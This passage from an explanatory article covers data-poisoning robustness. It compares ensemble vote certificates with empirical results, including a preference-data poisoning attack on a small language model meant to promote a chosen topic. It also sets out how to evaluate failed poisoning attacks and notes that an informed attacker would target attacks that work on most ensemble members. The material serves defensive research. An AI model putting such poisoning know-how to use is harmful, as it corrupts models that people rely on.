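An ensemble can also resist far more poison than its certificate covers. A vote of 20 models can guarantee protection against at most ten changed samples. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) poisoned 10% of the data used to teach a small language model which answers people prefer, in an attack meant to promote a chosen topic. For one topic, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model but only 1.5% of the time against a vote of 20.

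This result needs the same caution as any failed attack. A vote suppresses behaviour that most of the models don't share, so an attack that works on a third of them would fail, but one that works on two thirds might succeed more often than it would without the vote. An attacker who knows about the vote would aim for an attack that works on most of the models.

### What a sound evaluation reports

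An evaluation without a certificate can still make a failed attack more informative by ruling out particular causes of failure.

Running an attack from several random starts and with at least two different optimisers helps to rule out a poor local optimum as the reason it failed. Agreement between starts is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may all use the same labels or step size. A min-max or model-targeted attack searches differently from gradient ascent, so it is less likely to get stuck at the same poor optimum.

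A report of a failed attack should give the loss the attacker was maximising as well as the victim's accuracy. A low loss suggests that the search failed or that the constraints kept the attacker from raising it much. If the loss is high but accuracy has hardly changed, the attacker was maximising the wrong quantity, and optimising the same loss further may not help.

Testing an attack at several budgets shows whether it gets weaker with more poison, which the best possible attack would not do under the conditions described earlier. Even an unrealistically large budget is a useful check. At ε = 100%, an attacker who can choose labels freely can copy every clean sample and mislabel each copy by a fixed rule, such as labelling every 3 as a 4. The victim's training data then contains two equally common labels for every input, with nothing to indicate which is right, so its accuracy should drop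 to about half. An attack with the same freedom that does much less damage at this budget is badly optimised.

A simple baseline is just as important at small budgets. If flipping labels or using Cinà and colleagues' density rule does as much damage as an optimised attack, the experiment shows little about what optimisation can achieve.

The evaluator should train new victim models from scratch on the finished poison, using several seeds and settings that differ from those the attacker simulated, because poison can overfit to the simulation. The attacker should also know about any defence and be free to exploit it. In the digit experiments by Steinhardt and his co-authors, error was 40% when the attacker had that freedom and 4% when it did not.

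### A real barrier or a weak attack?

Some attacks fail because the victim is hard to damage. The classifier for the digits 1 and 7 is the clearest case, since the certificate rules out large damage even by attacks that nobody has invented. An argument by Koh and colleagues suggests that such resistance could be common for an ideal learner, one that directly minimises its number of training errors. Each poisoned sample would count as at most one error, so poison at a ratio of ε could raise the error on the clean training data by at most ε. For the Enron spam filter, 3% poison could raise an error of 3% to no more than 6%.

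The actual attack on Enron raised the error to 24% because the victim minimised hinge loss, which lets one extreme sample outweigh many ordinary ones. The argument also doesn't apply to new inputs. A deep network can classify every clean training sample correctly and still make more mistakes on test data. In this way, 2.6% poison can reduce a network's test accuracy by 14 points.

That last figure, from the 2025 attack, supports the opposite view, that earlier attacks on deep networks were weak because researchers had optimised them badly. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) had warned against relying on failed attacks. It accepts that success rates depend heavily on how researchers test an attack, but notes that attacks still succeed in many settings and stronger ones may follow.

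One better attack is enough to show that earlier ones were under-optimised, but only a proof can establish a limit on the damage any attack can do. For some linear classifiers with trustworthy filters, such proofs exist for poisoning budgets as high as 30%. For deep networks trained on photographs, the vote certificates cover only a few poisoned images, so the failure of an attack that uses hundreds doesn't show how much damage a better one could do.
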